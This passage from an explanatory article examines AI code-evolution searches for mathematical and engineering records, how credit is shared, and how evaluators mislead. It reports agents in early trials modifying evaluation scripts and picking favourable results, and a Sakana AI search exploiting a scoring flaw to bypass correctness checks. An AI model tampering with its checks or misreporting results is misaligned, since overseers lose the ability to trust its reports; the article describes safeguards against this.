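| Distance ratio, 16 points ↓ | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
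| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because testing all three methods on a single problem cost more than $70. Luck could have changed several of these results, so they don't show that the simple method is better, but they give little evidence that ShinkaEvolve's careful choice of parents helped. The researchers had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there. They also adjusted its settings because the defaults weren't competitive.

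Independent sampling, which gives the model no feedback, produced a circle packing with a score of 2.632, about 96% of the way from the simple grid to the record. The credit for that much of the improvement belongs to the model's prior knowledge, the prompt and the numerical routines in its programs. The model couldn't have memorised AlphaEvolve's packing, because its training data ended in January 2025, months before that result came out.

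A search loop also doesn't guarantee progress. Gideoni and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, for 300 rounds with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. Its best circle packing scored 2.541, the same as the grid with one small circle in a gap.

Other tests favour a more elaborate search. When Lange and colleagues tested parts of ShinkaEvolve separately, their weighted choice of parents beat both hill climbing and a control that always edited the starting program. That control may have been weaker than independent sampling, which lets the model write a whole program from scratch rather than keep editing a poor one. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a later open system, beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The design of the search can therefore matter, but comparing elaborate systems with each other doesn't show that any of them beats simple sampling.

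### Where AlphaEvolve stayed ahead

The clearest exception to the baselines' success is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, because six equal coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. Neither baseline got beyond 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached only 402.

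Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, give one reason this problem is so hard for a search. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the text of the original paper and asked it to rebuild the earlier arrangement of 592 spheres. The reconstruction took about 20 exchanges, and the unfinished versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres. A search that keeps only high-scoring programs would have discarded the idea long before it worked.

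AlphaEvolve's lead on the kissing number could come from its search, a larger budget, expert guidance or a better starting point, and the published comparison can't show how much each contributed. Gideoni and colleagues argue that simple methods would also hold up with larger budgets. They cite later work on formal proofs, where a very simple system came close to AlphaEvolve on a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment. But that was a different kind of problem, and they didn't give the simple methods AlphaEvolve's resources on the kissing number.

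### What the prompt contributes

Besides the rules, ShinkaEvolve's original prompt for the circles included the best known total (2.635), advice to use circles of different sizes, suggestions for where to put the larger and smaller ones, and a recommendation to use SLSQP. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. The system reached its record packing in all three runs with the hints and in one run without them.

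Six runs are too few to measure the prompt's effect. Even if the prompt made no difference, all three expert runs would be among the four successes one time in five. The main comparison also used a single run with the minimal prompt, which is a poor guide to what ShinkaEvolve usually achieves.

The expert prompt made both baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints came from watching ShinkaEvolve fail and so corrected that system's typical mistakes. Giving every method the same prompt can therefore still be unfair if the prompt was developed for one of them.

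Giving the model a function that calculates the best radii for any given centres worked better. With this function in the prompt, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's packing with 1,000 programs in an earlier version of the study. Two circles whose centres are a distance d apart don't overlap as long as rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ d. When the centres are fixed, this condition is linear in the radii, so a standard method called linear programming can find the best radii exactly. A person's insight replaced the search for radii, so the model's programs only had to search for the 52 coordinates of the centres.

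### A better problem statement

The uncertainty inequality shows even more clearly how much people can contribute before the search begins. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each stops taking negative values beyond some distance from zero, and the product of these two distances can't fall below a certain constant. Nobody knows the constant exactly, but the product for any suitable function is an upper limit on it, so the search looks for a function with a small product.

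Mathematicians had built such functions by adding four standard terms in chosen amounts, which gave a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept their formulation and lowered the limit to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines found the same value. Because four very different search procedures agreed, 0.3521 is probably the best limit that four terms can give.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

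Gideoni and colleagues also made three other problems harder by restricting the search space. For instance, when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, every method ended at 2.514. Lower scores were expected, since a smaller space can't contain a better answer, but the simple and elaborate methods again reached almost the same values. However, the researchers improved the formulation of only one problem, which involves very few numbers. On harder problems such as the kissing number, the methods are still far from any common limit, and a better search could make a real difference to the results.

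In Novikov and colleagues' diagram of AlphaEvolve, the human defines the "what" and the system works out the "how". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months on the "what", refining their problem statements as early results exposed constraints they hadn't thought to write down. Most of this work isn't visible in the final prompt or the record.

### Equations and a general solver

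In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote packing problems as equations, much like those for the 26 circles. They gave these to two general-purpose solvers, the open-source SCIP and the commercial FICO Xpress, and used no language model.

A global solver divides the space of possible solutions into regions. For each region, it solves an easier problem to get an optimistic estimate of the best solution inside. If that estimate is worse than the best solution found so far, it discards the region. Once no remaining region could hold a better solution, it has proved that its solution is the best possible.

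The solvers did not come close to such a proof for the large packings. With 32 circles in the square, for example, the circles can't cover more area than the square has, and for a fixed total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. This gives an upper limit of √(32/π), or about 3.19, which leaves a large gap above the best known total of 2.94. The solvers found their records by searching for good solutions, typically running local searches from random starts for 5,000 seconds and then a global search for up to 10,000 seconds.

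| Problem | Previous best | Solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 circles in a square | 2.93794 (AlphaEvolve) | 2.93957 |
| 26 circles in a rectangle | 2.638 | 2.63930 |
| 27 circles in a rectangle | 2.687 | 2.69015 |

The rectangles have the same perimeter as the square, but the solver can vary their proportions. To allow this, Berthold and colleagues only had to turn one fixed number in the equations into a variable. They report no new record for 26 circles in the square, the case the code-evolution systems had competed on. They matched the best known results on most of the other circle problems. The solvers usually came within 1% of those results in seconds, though the reported times leave out some of the preliminary searches.

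Two of the five researchers, Berthold and Pólik, work for FICO, which sells Xpress. The other three work at the Zuse Institute Berlin, which develops SCIP. All five therefore have an interest in showing that solvers work well. This casts little doubt on the validity of the packings, because the researchers published their solutions and checked those for the AlphaEvolve problems with AlphaEvolve's own code. But it could have influenced which problems they chose, since packing a few dozen shapes suits their method.

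They acknowledge that the kissing number problem suits it much less. An arrangement of 593 spheres has 175,528 pairs that mustn't overlap, compared with 325 for 26 circles. The solver results therefore show that AlphaEvolve wasn't necessary for some of its records, but they don't show this for all of them.

People also contribute to results found with a solver. The circle equations need only school geometry, but packing circles into an ellipse took specialist knowledge. Berthold and colleagues tested two versions of the same equations on 750 polygon problems, one with an extra rule about how far apart the centres must be. The other rules already implied this one, yet the solvers found a packing in 734 cases with it and only 416 without it. The wording of a problem can affect a solver's results as much as a language model's.

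### Giving the model a smaller job

ImprovEvolve combines the two approaches. Instead of asking a model for a complete program that solves the problem, Kravatskiy and colleagues ask for three functions: one creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it by a chosen amount. Fixed code then runs them in a search called basin-hopping, a method from 1997:

1. Create ten starting arrangements, improve each, and keep the best.
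2. Disturb the best arrangement and improve the result.
3. Keep the new arrangement if it is at least as good.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller disturbances, then go back to large ones.

Large disturbances let the search leave one local optimum and look for another. The language model still evolves the three functions, but it doesn't have to invent the overall search method.

The main test was to pack 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon. Kravatskiy and colleagues ran ImprovEvolve three times, along with GigaEvo, the code-evolution system they had built it on. The conditions were the same, except that GigaEvo's model had to write the whole program. The outer hexagon's side length averaged 3.9261 for ImprovEvolve and 3.9309 for GigaEvo, a gap about three times the spread between runs. This is good evidence that the division of work helped on this problem, although some of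 the credit belongs to basin-hopping itself.

The program that ImprovEvolve developed for 11 hexagons also worked for other numbers of hexagons. An expert then edited it slightly, mainly by switching to the SLSQP optimizer and loosening some limits.

| Hexagons | Best before AI | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | ImprovEvolve | ImprovEvolve, edited by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9434 | 3.9301 | 3.92451 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
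| 12 | 4.0000 | 3.9419 | 3.94165 | 3.9416 | 3.9416 |
| 14 | 4.2724 | – | 4.26900 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 |
| 15 | 4.4541 | – | 4.44728 | 4.4473 | 4.4473 |
| 16 | 4.5363 | – | 4.52788 | 4.5275 | 4.5275 |
| 17 | 4.6188 | – | 4.61362 | 4.6188 | 4.6136 |
| 23 | 5.4286 | – | 5.40001 | 5.4848 | 5.4000 |

Kravatskiy and colleagues reported several wins over the solvers, but they compared against older solver results. The table uses newer ones from Berthold and colleagues, which agree with ImprovEvolve's best to about four decimal places in six of the seven cases. ImprovEvolve is still slightly ahead for 16 hexagons. For 14, 17 and 23, it needed the expert's edits to match the solvers.

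When Kravatskiy and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to adjust the program's settings instead, the result for 11 hexagons got worse, from 3.9245 to 3.9270. The model's changes sounded reasonable, but it didn't test them. An agent that could run each change and see the score might do better.

### One record, several contributors

Sometimes credit for a record must be shared with a series of earlier results. One example is the second autocorrelation inequality, which concerns a function that is never negative and its autoconvolution, the function made by combining it with itself. The score measures how close the autoconvolution comes to a flat block, which would score 1.

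| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Best before AlphaEvolve | 0.88922 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 0.8962 |
| Jaech and Joseph, 2025 | 0.94136 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 0.96102 |
| ImprovEvolve on its own, 2026 | 0.9512 |
| ImprovEvolve, edited by an expert and starting from AlphaEvolve's solution | 0.96258 |

The searches represent the function as a series of steps, and more steps allow a finer shape. AlphaEvolve's solution from Georgiev and colleagues has 50,000 steps, and ImprovEvolve did not match its score on its own. To set the record, Kravatskiy and colleagues started from AlphaEvolve's solution, and an expert changed ImprovEvolve's program so that it could use up to 1.6 million steps. The record therefore combines AlphaEvolve's function, code that a language model evolved, a numerical solver for fine adjustment, and a person's decision to enlarge the search space.

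### Could an agent improve the problem statement?

If the problem statement matters so much, automating it would be valuable. Lange and colleagues list this as a future direction for ShinkaEvolve, which still relies on people to define the objective and the evaluator. Gideoni and colleagues also call for systems able to change the parts of a problem that people now fix in advance.

The stent researchers' test with a metal bar showed that current models can do some of this work. Writing the circle conditions as equations for a solver looks easier than setting up that simulation. A code-evolution system can also help when nobody knows a compact set of equations, because it needs only a program that checks answers. But translating a known problem correctly is different from finding a formulation that makes a better answer possible.

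An agent that can rewrite the problem could also make it easier by mistake, or replace it with a different one. In the case of the uncertainty inequality, adding more terms changed which functions the search could build, but every function still had to satisfy the original conditions, and the score still measured the same product. An agent could safely try many such formulations if a separate evaluator tested each result against the original problem.

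### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

In 2026, AI-assisted searches set a series of records in the study of elliptic curves, a much older field. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 7x + 12. Mathematicians are especially interested in its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A geometric rule combines any two of these points to give another. The curve's rank is the number of independent rational points, roughly those that the rule can't make from one another. Nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily large.

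In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in 18 years, as Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* reported. On August 20, 2026, a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* credits both curves to an internal Anthropic version of Claude, together with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li have since found a curve of rank at least 32. The record page *Rank ≥ 32* gives its equation and 32 independent points.

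These results are very hard to find but easy to check. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's entry for the rank-31 curve, *curve #302*, lists 31 points and an equation with a 67-digit coefficient. A computer can check that each point satisfies the equation and then test whether the points are independent. If they are, the rank is at least 31.

The record-setting searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to the November 2026 article "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Epoch AI had included the rank-30 problem in its collection hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve it, but AI extended a known method instead.

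Claude still made a real contribution. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that mathematicians had spent years on the search and Claude beat their record in days. Elkies deserves the credit for the underlying technique, and Claude, Alpöge and Howell share the credit for taking the search further. Dividing the credit among those three is harder, because a list of independent points proves a curve's rank but doesn't show how much computing or human guidance it took to find the curve. A fair test of Claude's contribution would give experts the same technique, computers and time, but not the model.

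## How can a high score be wrong?

A list of independent points settles a question about an elliptic curve because the check is exact and measures what mathematicians want to know. Few evaluators meet both conditions. An evaluator may let candidates break the rules slightly, give a different score on every run, or measure something other than the real goal. A simulator may also leave out physics that decides whether a design works. People can use a flawed evaluator for years without trouble, but a search keeps whatever scores highest, including candidates that score highly only because of the flaw.

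### How much overlap is allowed?

Computers store most numbers to about 16 significant digits, so circles that should just touch can appear to overlap slightly. Many checkers therefore accept a small overlap, but the amount they accept varies. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the packing of 26 circles in a square, AlphaEvolve's checker accepts no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's accepts 0.0000001 and OpenEvolve's accepts 0.000001. Two circles with radii of 0.1000004 and centres 0.2 apart overlap by 0.0000008, so only OpenEvolve's checker would accept them.

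The search makes the circles as large as it can, so it tends to use up the tolerance. Berthold and colleagues warn of the same tendency in conventional solvers.

Shrinking every radius by the checker's tolerance, t, removes any violation the checker could have let through, because the gap between any two circles grows by 2t and the gap between a circle and the wall grows by t. The sum of the 26 radii falls by 26t, which is 0.000026 for OpenEvolve's tolerance and 0.0000026 for ShinkaEvolve's. A gain larger than this can't come from the tolerance alone.

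The table shows the published records with the correction applied. Wang and colleagues' system, ThetaEvolve, uses OpenEvolve's tolerance and retrains a small language model during the search.

| New result | Compared with | Gain | Largest correction | Does the gain survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2.63586276 | Earlier best, 2.634 | 0.0019 | 0 | Yes |
| ShinkaEvolve, 2.63598283 | AlphaEvolve | 0.000120 | 0.0000026 | Yes |
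| ThetaEvolve, 2.6359857 | AlphaEvolve | 0.000123 | 0.000026 | Yes |
| ThetaEvolve, 2.63598308 | ShinkaEvolve | 0.00000025 | At least 0.0000026 | Unclear |

ThetaEvolve has two totals. Wang and colleagues use the lower one to compare it with ShinkaEvolve, apparently after shrinking each circle by about 0.0000001. With that total, ThetaEvolve leads by 0.00000025, a tenth of what ShinkaEvolve's tolerance could have added to ShinkaEvolve's total. Elsewhere, the paper gives ShinkaEvolve's total as 2.635983283, which would put ShinkaEvolve ahead. To settle which total is higher, someone would have to run both sets of coordinates through the same strict checker.

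Gideoni and colleagues avoid such disputes by treating two results as equal if they differ by less than about one part in 100,000. For 26 circles, that is 0.000026, which happens to match the correction for OpenEvolve's tolerance. Under this rule, ThetaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve tie, and both still beat AlphaEvolve.

Berthold and colleagues chose to remove the violations instead. They did this for their solver records in three steps:

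1. They ran the solvers with a tolerance of 0.00000001, a hundredth of the usual value.
2. They made each constraint slightly stricter than necessary, so that a solution breaking the strict version by that amount would still satisfy the original.
3. They adjusted the solution with extra-precise arithmetic. For circles, they kept the centres fixed and changed all the radii by the same amount until the tightest gap closed. They then enlarged each circle in turn, smallest first, until it almost touched something, leaving a margin of 10⁻¹⁵.

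The result then had to pass every constraint with zero tolerance in ordinary computer arithmetic. This isn't a mathematical proof, because that arithmetic rounds, but the possible rounding error is tiny compared with the gains. Their packing of 32 circles beat the previous best by 0.0016, about 50 times the most that OpenEvolve's tolerance could have added.

Rounding in old records causes a similar problem. The standard list of circle packings gives only three decimal places, so Berthold and colleagues may have beaten more of its entries without being able to tell.

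In engineering, a tolerance is often harmless, which can be checked by converting it into the units of the objective. In the office-building study, a design could leave up to 0.001 kilowatt-hours of demand unmet over a year. That much electricity costs a small fraction of a cent, so the tolerance can't explain a saving of thousands of euros.

### The luckiest of many

Many evaluators give a slightly different score each time they test the same candidate. Picking the highest score then favours lucky candidates as well as good ones.

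Suppose n candidates are equally good and each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The chance that one score lies less than z standard deviations above the true value is Φ(z), the standard normal distribution function, so the chance that all n scores do is Φ(z)ⁿ. With 100 candidates and z = 2, this is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one score is too high by two standard deviations or more.

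Averaging over all possible values of the highest score gives the expected exaggeration:

exaggeration = σ × ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

where φ is the bell curve itself. The integral has no simple formula for large n, but a computer can evaluate it easily.

| Candidates scored | Expected exaggeration of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 15 | 1.74σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

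The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the noise in the scores. In the stent study, a single score had a standard deviation of about 0.0015, so the best of 15 equally good designs would look about 0.0026 better than it was, only a twentieth of the improvement the agent achieved.

Real candidates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If their true values also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation s, then on average the share of an apparent lead that is real is

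s² / (s² + σ²).

Half the lead is real when the candidates' true scores differ by as much as the noise, but only a tenth is real when they differ by a third as much. Candidates are often nearly alike late in a local search, so a new best score is the weakest evidence of a real improvement at that stage.

### A lead that disappeared on retesting

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine the replies into one answer. The scaffolds had to answer questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that is now obsolete.

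Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to search for scaffolds over 75 generations. They scored each one by running it three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 competition. The winning scaffold had three "experts" solve the problem, a critic review each solution, and an editor write the final answer. It beat majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

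Gideoni and colleagues compared this scaffold with those from ADAS, an earlier search system, and from independent sampling, which here meant scoring 50 scaffolds and keeping the best. On the 2025 competition, the accuracy of every scaffold found by a search fell by more than 10%, while the accuracy of majority voting fell by about 5%. All the searched scaffolds were less accurate than majority voting on that competition.

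The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because the same scaffolds also scored below the accuracy the searches had reported when the researchers ran them ten times on the 2024 questions. ShinkaEvolve's apparent disadvantage against independent sampling disappeared too. A run of its scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold found by independent sampling.

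This is unsurprising given how large the noise is. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a typical scaffold needs more than 60 runs per question to reduce the standard deviation of its accuracy to half a percentage point. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with three runs it would be about 0.5 × √(60/3), or 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than it was.

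Running every scaffold 60 times would cost 20 times as much, and a single evaluation often already costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues suggest an evaluation cascade instead, which tests every candidate cheaply and then retests the top fifth more thoroughly. This costs about half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly. The second round has to use fresh runs, because lucky scores from the first would otherwise carry over.

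They also recommend choosing the scaffold with the highest probability of dominance, the chance that one run of it beats one run of each rival. For example, a steady scaffold that always scores 20% would usually beat an erratic one that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time, even though the erratic one has the higher average, 20.8%. The steady one is the better choice for someone who will run it once, but someone who can run it many times and recognise a perfect result would prefer the erratic one. This measure therefore changes the goal as well as reducing the influence of rare lucky runs.

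With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as majority voting over ten answers, which takes only a few lines of code. Better evaluation helped, but the search still hadn't clearly beaten this simple method.

Even choosing between two options can exaggerate a result. *NeutronGym* describes a choice between two saved versions of a model trained on one of its tasks. The chosen version solved 51.0% of the problems used to make the choice, but 44.3% of a fresh set. With 300 problems, each percentage has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so picking the better of two equal versions would add only about 1.6 points on average. The rest of the drop may be chance. The researchers reported the lower figure as their result, which is the right practice whatever caused the drop.

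### A correct answer to the wrong problem

Repeated tests don't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing, because the score will be wrong in the same way every time. A small programming error can cause this. One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, the third autocorrelation inequality, concerns a function that may take negative values. The score depends on the largest absolute value of the function's convolution with itself.

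AlphaEvolve's scorer found the largest value and then removed its sign, when it should have removed the signs first. For the values 1 and −5, it would return 1 instead of 5. The search could therefore create deep negative dips without a penalty. Wang and colleagues explain that neither AlphaEvolve's reported bound of 1.4557 nor the earlier bound of 1.4581 holds when they score the functions with the correct formula. Both correct scores are substantially higher, which is worse. With a corrected scorer, ThetaEvolve's best result was 1.4930.

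The scorer's code was short and public, so other researchers could find the mistake. In less formal problems, even the people who write the objective may not know what it should reward. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) studies this in a search for programs that solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. The solver must set many yes/no variables to satisfy every condition in a long list, each involving three variables.

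The researchers wanted solvers that work on large puzzles, but these take a long time to test. They therefore wrote one objective that used results from smaller puzzles to predict how much work a puzzle with 2,000 variables would take. Such predictions depend heavily on how the work is assumed to grow with puzzle size. Suppose a solver needs 1,000 steps for 160 variables and 3,000 for 320. A puzzle with 2,560 variables will take 81,000 steps if the number of steps triples whenever the size doubles, but about 14 billion if it triples with every extra 160 variables.

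The objective combined both kinds of prediction, giving more weight to the one that fitted better. Design 247, a solver whose results fitted the optimistic pattern almost perfectly, ranked second out of 414 designs, although the researchers had tested it only on puzzles with up to 320 variables. Design 340, which had solved most puzzles with 1,810 variables, ranked sixth.

### Can many objectives correct one another?

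Zhang and colleagues propose a consensus of many imperfect objectives. In their system, language models wrote 42 objectives during the search, and each one ranked all the designs. The weight of an objective was

weight = agreement × 0.9^age,

where agreement is how closely its ranking typically matched the others. They measured the match between two rankings as the share of design pairs that both put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If two objectives agree on 90% of pairs and disagree on 10%, the match is 0.8. An objective that mostly contradicted the others received no weight. Age is the number of rounds between an objective's creation and that of the newest one, so old objectives gradually lost influence.

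The consensus ranked design 247 in 172nd place because many of the newer objectives rewarded solvers for actually solving large puzzles. But a better ranking didn't reliably lead to a better search. For each search, the table shows the largest puzzle size at which the best solver could solve most puzzles within a set number of steps. Every search began with a solver that could handle 453 variables.

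| Objective during the search | After 56 new designs | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own prediction, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Researchers' own prediction, second run | 640 | 640 |
| Consensus | 905 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without an agent reviewing the objectives | 905 | 905 |
| Share of 320-variable puzzles solved | 453 | 453 |

The flawed prediction produced both the best search and one of the worst. It also produced the fastest solver, which needed a median of 68,000 steps on new puzzles with 1,810 variables, compared with 113,000 for the fastest consensus solver tested. Each objective had one or two runs, so luck could explain much of this. The objective in the last row failed for a simpler reason. The starting solver could already handle most puzzles with 320 variables, which left little improvement to reward.

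A consensus also fails if most of the objectives share a mistake, and the same language model wrote nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues added an agent that can change the weights, but that agent used the same model. Testing design 247 on larger puzzles before ranking it so high would have been a more direct remedy. The researchers did test their eventual winners on new and larger puzzles. On puzzles with 2,560 variables, design 340 needed a median of 655,000 steps, while the tuned original solver hadn't solved half of them after 25 million steps.

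### When a search finds a way around the test

The best-known case in this field is from February 2025, when Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced a system in which language models wrote code for graphics chips. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside programmers ran some of the code and found that it was no faster. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the search had found a flaw in how the scoring program handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. It strengthened the scoring program and said it would revise its results.

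A high score can be wrong without anyone intending it. If one program in a thousand is invalid but happens to pass the check and receives an enormous score, the search will keep it and build on it.

Since then, researchers have taken more care to protect the evaluator. ThetaEvolve keeps its scorer in a separate file that the evolving programs can't change. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents fixed roles and limited access after agents in early, less restricted trials modified evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results.

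Protecting the scorer from tampering doesn't help if a high score is too easy to get legitimately. *NeutronGym* describes nine ways to score well without designing anything, found by trying to beat its evaluator before trusting it. In one task, training raised a small model's success rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, but the task description included the two limits that determined the answer. A simple rule that copied those two numbers into the design, without a language model, succeeded 96.3% of the time.

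They now test every new task with three kinds of shortcut: giving one fixed answer to every problem, using rules to copy or calculate an answer from the description, and applying each problem's solution to all the others. They reject a task if copying works, or if the best fixed answer could solve more than 20% of the problems, allowing for sampling error. Four of their task designs failed these tests.

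One bad task still got through. In about a quarter of its problems, any design that let enough neutrons pass would succeed, so no single design stood out. The researchers noticed only when they looked at the successful designs: 141 successes used just 42 different designs, whereas 230 successes in a sound task used 225.

Another safeguard is to calculate the best score that is physically possible. In two of *NeutronGym*'s tasks, a conservation law limits how intense the beam can be, and the evaluator rejects any design that exceeds this limit by more than 10%. The same idea works for code. If a program must read one gigabyte of data on a chip that can read two terabytes per second, it needs at least half a millisecond, so a measured time of a tenth of a millisecond must be an error.

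### Has the simulation converged?

A simulator can have the right objective and still calculate it inaccurately. Most simulators work with a mesh of small elements, as the stent simulation did, and many also divide time into short steps. Smaller elements and steps usually give more accurate results but take longer to compute. A simulation has converged when making them smaller no longer changes the answer enough to matter.

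For many methods, the result with element size h is roughly

result = exact solution + C × hᵖ,

where C depends on the design and p on the method. If p is 2, halving the elements cuts the error to a quarter. The invented example below compares the peak stress in two designs as the mesh becomes finer.

| Element size | Original design | New design | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 100.0 | 90.0 | 10.0% |
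| 2 mm | 104.0 | 99.0 | 4.8% |
| 1 mm | 105.0 | 101.25 | 3.6% |
| Estimated limit | 105.3 | 102.0 | 3.2% |

Each change is a quarter of the one before, so the remaining changes add up to a third of the latest one, which gives the estimates in the last row. Two thirds of the original improvement was mesh error, because the new design has narrow features that large elements can't represent properly.

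A search can easily produce this situation because it tries many shapes and is more likely to select those whose stress the mesh underestimates most. This resembles selecting lucky scores, except that rerunning the same simulation repeats the error.

Some results never settle on a value as the elements shrink. For example, the stress at a perfectly sharp inside corner is infinite in an ideal elastic material, so the calculated stress keeps rising. The designer then has to round the corner, as it would be in a real part, or measure something else.

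Time steps need the same test. Euler's method, one of the simplest ways to move a simulation forward, adds a little energy to anything that swings. A frictionless pendulum's swing should stay the same size, but if it swings back and forth every 0.63 seconds, Euler's method makes the swing grow in the first second by 64% with steps of 0.01 seconds, 28% with steps of 0.005, and 5% with steps of 0.001. This error is larger for faster swings, so a search for the device that swings most widely would drift towards fast ones for no physical reason.

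A simulation that follows random particles must use enough of them for its results to converge. *NeutronGym* accepts a design only if the detector records at least 500 events. With 500 equally weighted neutrons in a bell-shaped beam, the measured width has a random error of about 1/√1,000, or 3%, while the task allows a total error of 5%. Halving the random error takes four times as many neutrons.

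The researchers checked how much this matters by simulating 230 successful designs again, each with three new sets of random numbers. Only 80% of the designs succeeded all three times, and 5% failed all three times. Most of the failures were narrow misses. The trained model's 77% success rate would therefore be somewhat lower if each design had to pass repeatedly, but it would still be far above the untrained model's 11%.

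Running the design in a second, independently written simulator can reveal errors that a finer mesh would not, such as a programming mistake or a poor choice of numerical method. The second simulator should use a different method if possible. But if both simulators use the same equations and material data, their results can match exactly and still be wrong about the real object.

### What the simulation leaves out

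A converged simulation solves its equations accurately, but the equations may omit something important. *NeutronGym*'s simulations leave out gravity and background radiation and assume perfect detectors. A rough calculation can show whether leaving out gravity matters. A neutron with a wavelength of 2 ångströms travels at about 2,000 metres per second, so it falls half a millimetre over 20 metres. At 10 ångströms it travels at about 400 metres per second and falls 12.5 millimetres over the same distance. Leaving out gravity could therefore be reasonable at 2 ångströms but seriously misleading at 10.

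When a rough calculation can't settle the question, the design needs a test in a more complete model. In the clearest recent example, the pilot stent design's 25% improvement shrank to 14% in a simulation that included crimping and used a different alloy.

The original design has to go through the same test, because an omission that affects both designs equally may not change which is better. It also helps to test several of the best candidates, not just the winner. The search ranked them with the faster model, and if their scores were close, the more complete model may well rank them differently. At 30 hours per simulation, testing the original and the five best candidates one after another would take about a week.

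## What changes when the test is a laboratory experiment?

A laboratory experiment tests the real object, so its result includes the effects of any impurities or side reactions, even ones nobody anticipated. Unlike a simulation, it shows what actually happened to a particular sample under a particular treatment, but it doesn't explain the result or show that another sample would behave the same way. For the agent, experiments are also slower and less precise than simulations, and they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the candidate.

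### A slower and noisier loop

Many experiments take hours or days, but a robot can run hundreds side by side. Suppose each experiment takes 20 hours and the agent can run 1,000 of them. Running them one at a time would take more than two years, though the agent could learn from each result before choosing the next candidate. Running them in five batches of 200 would take about four days, but the agent could use earlier results to choose new candidates only four times.

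Averaging measurements from several copies of the same mixture reduces random error, as it does for noisy simulations. But the copies may share an error, perhaps because the robot filled them all from the same badly mixed bottle, and averaging doesn't remove that. Laboratories therefore add samples with known results to each batch.

Failed runs are also harder to interpret. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, mixes and heats powders to make solid materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 30% of the lab's 353 recipes produced the intended material. A failure could mean that the recipe was wrong, that the powder needed longer in the furnace, or that the material isn't stable at all. The researchers obtained two more of the intended materials by regrinding some failed samples by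 hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

People also decide in advance what the agent may try. The A-Lab handles its samples in open air, so the researchers considered only materials they expected not to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. A dangerous or impossible candidate wastes some computing time in a simulation, but in a laboratory it can waste expensive ingredients or hurt someone, so the checks have to come before the experiment.

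### A campaign with thousands of protein mixtures

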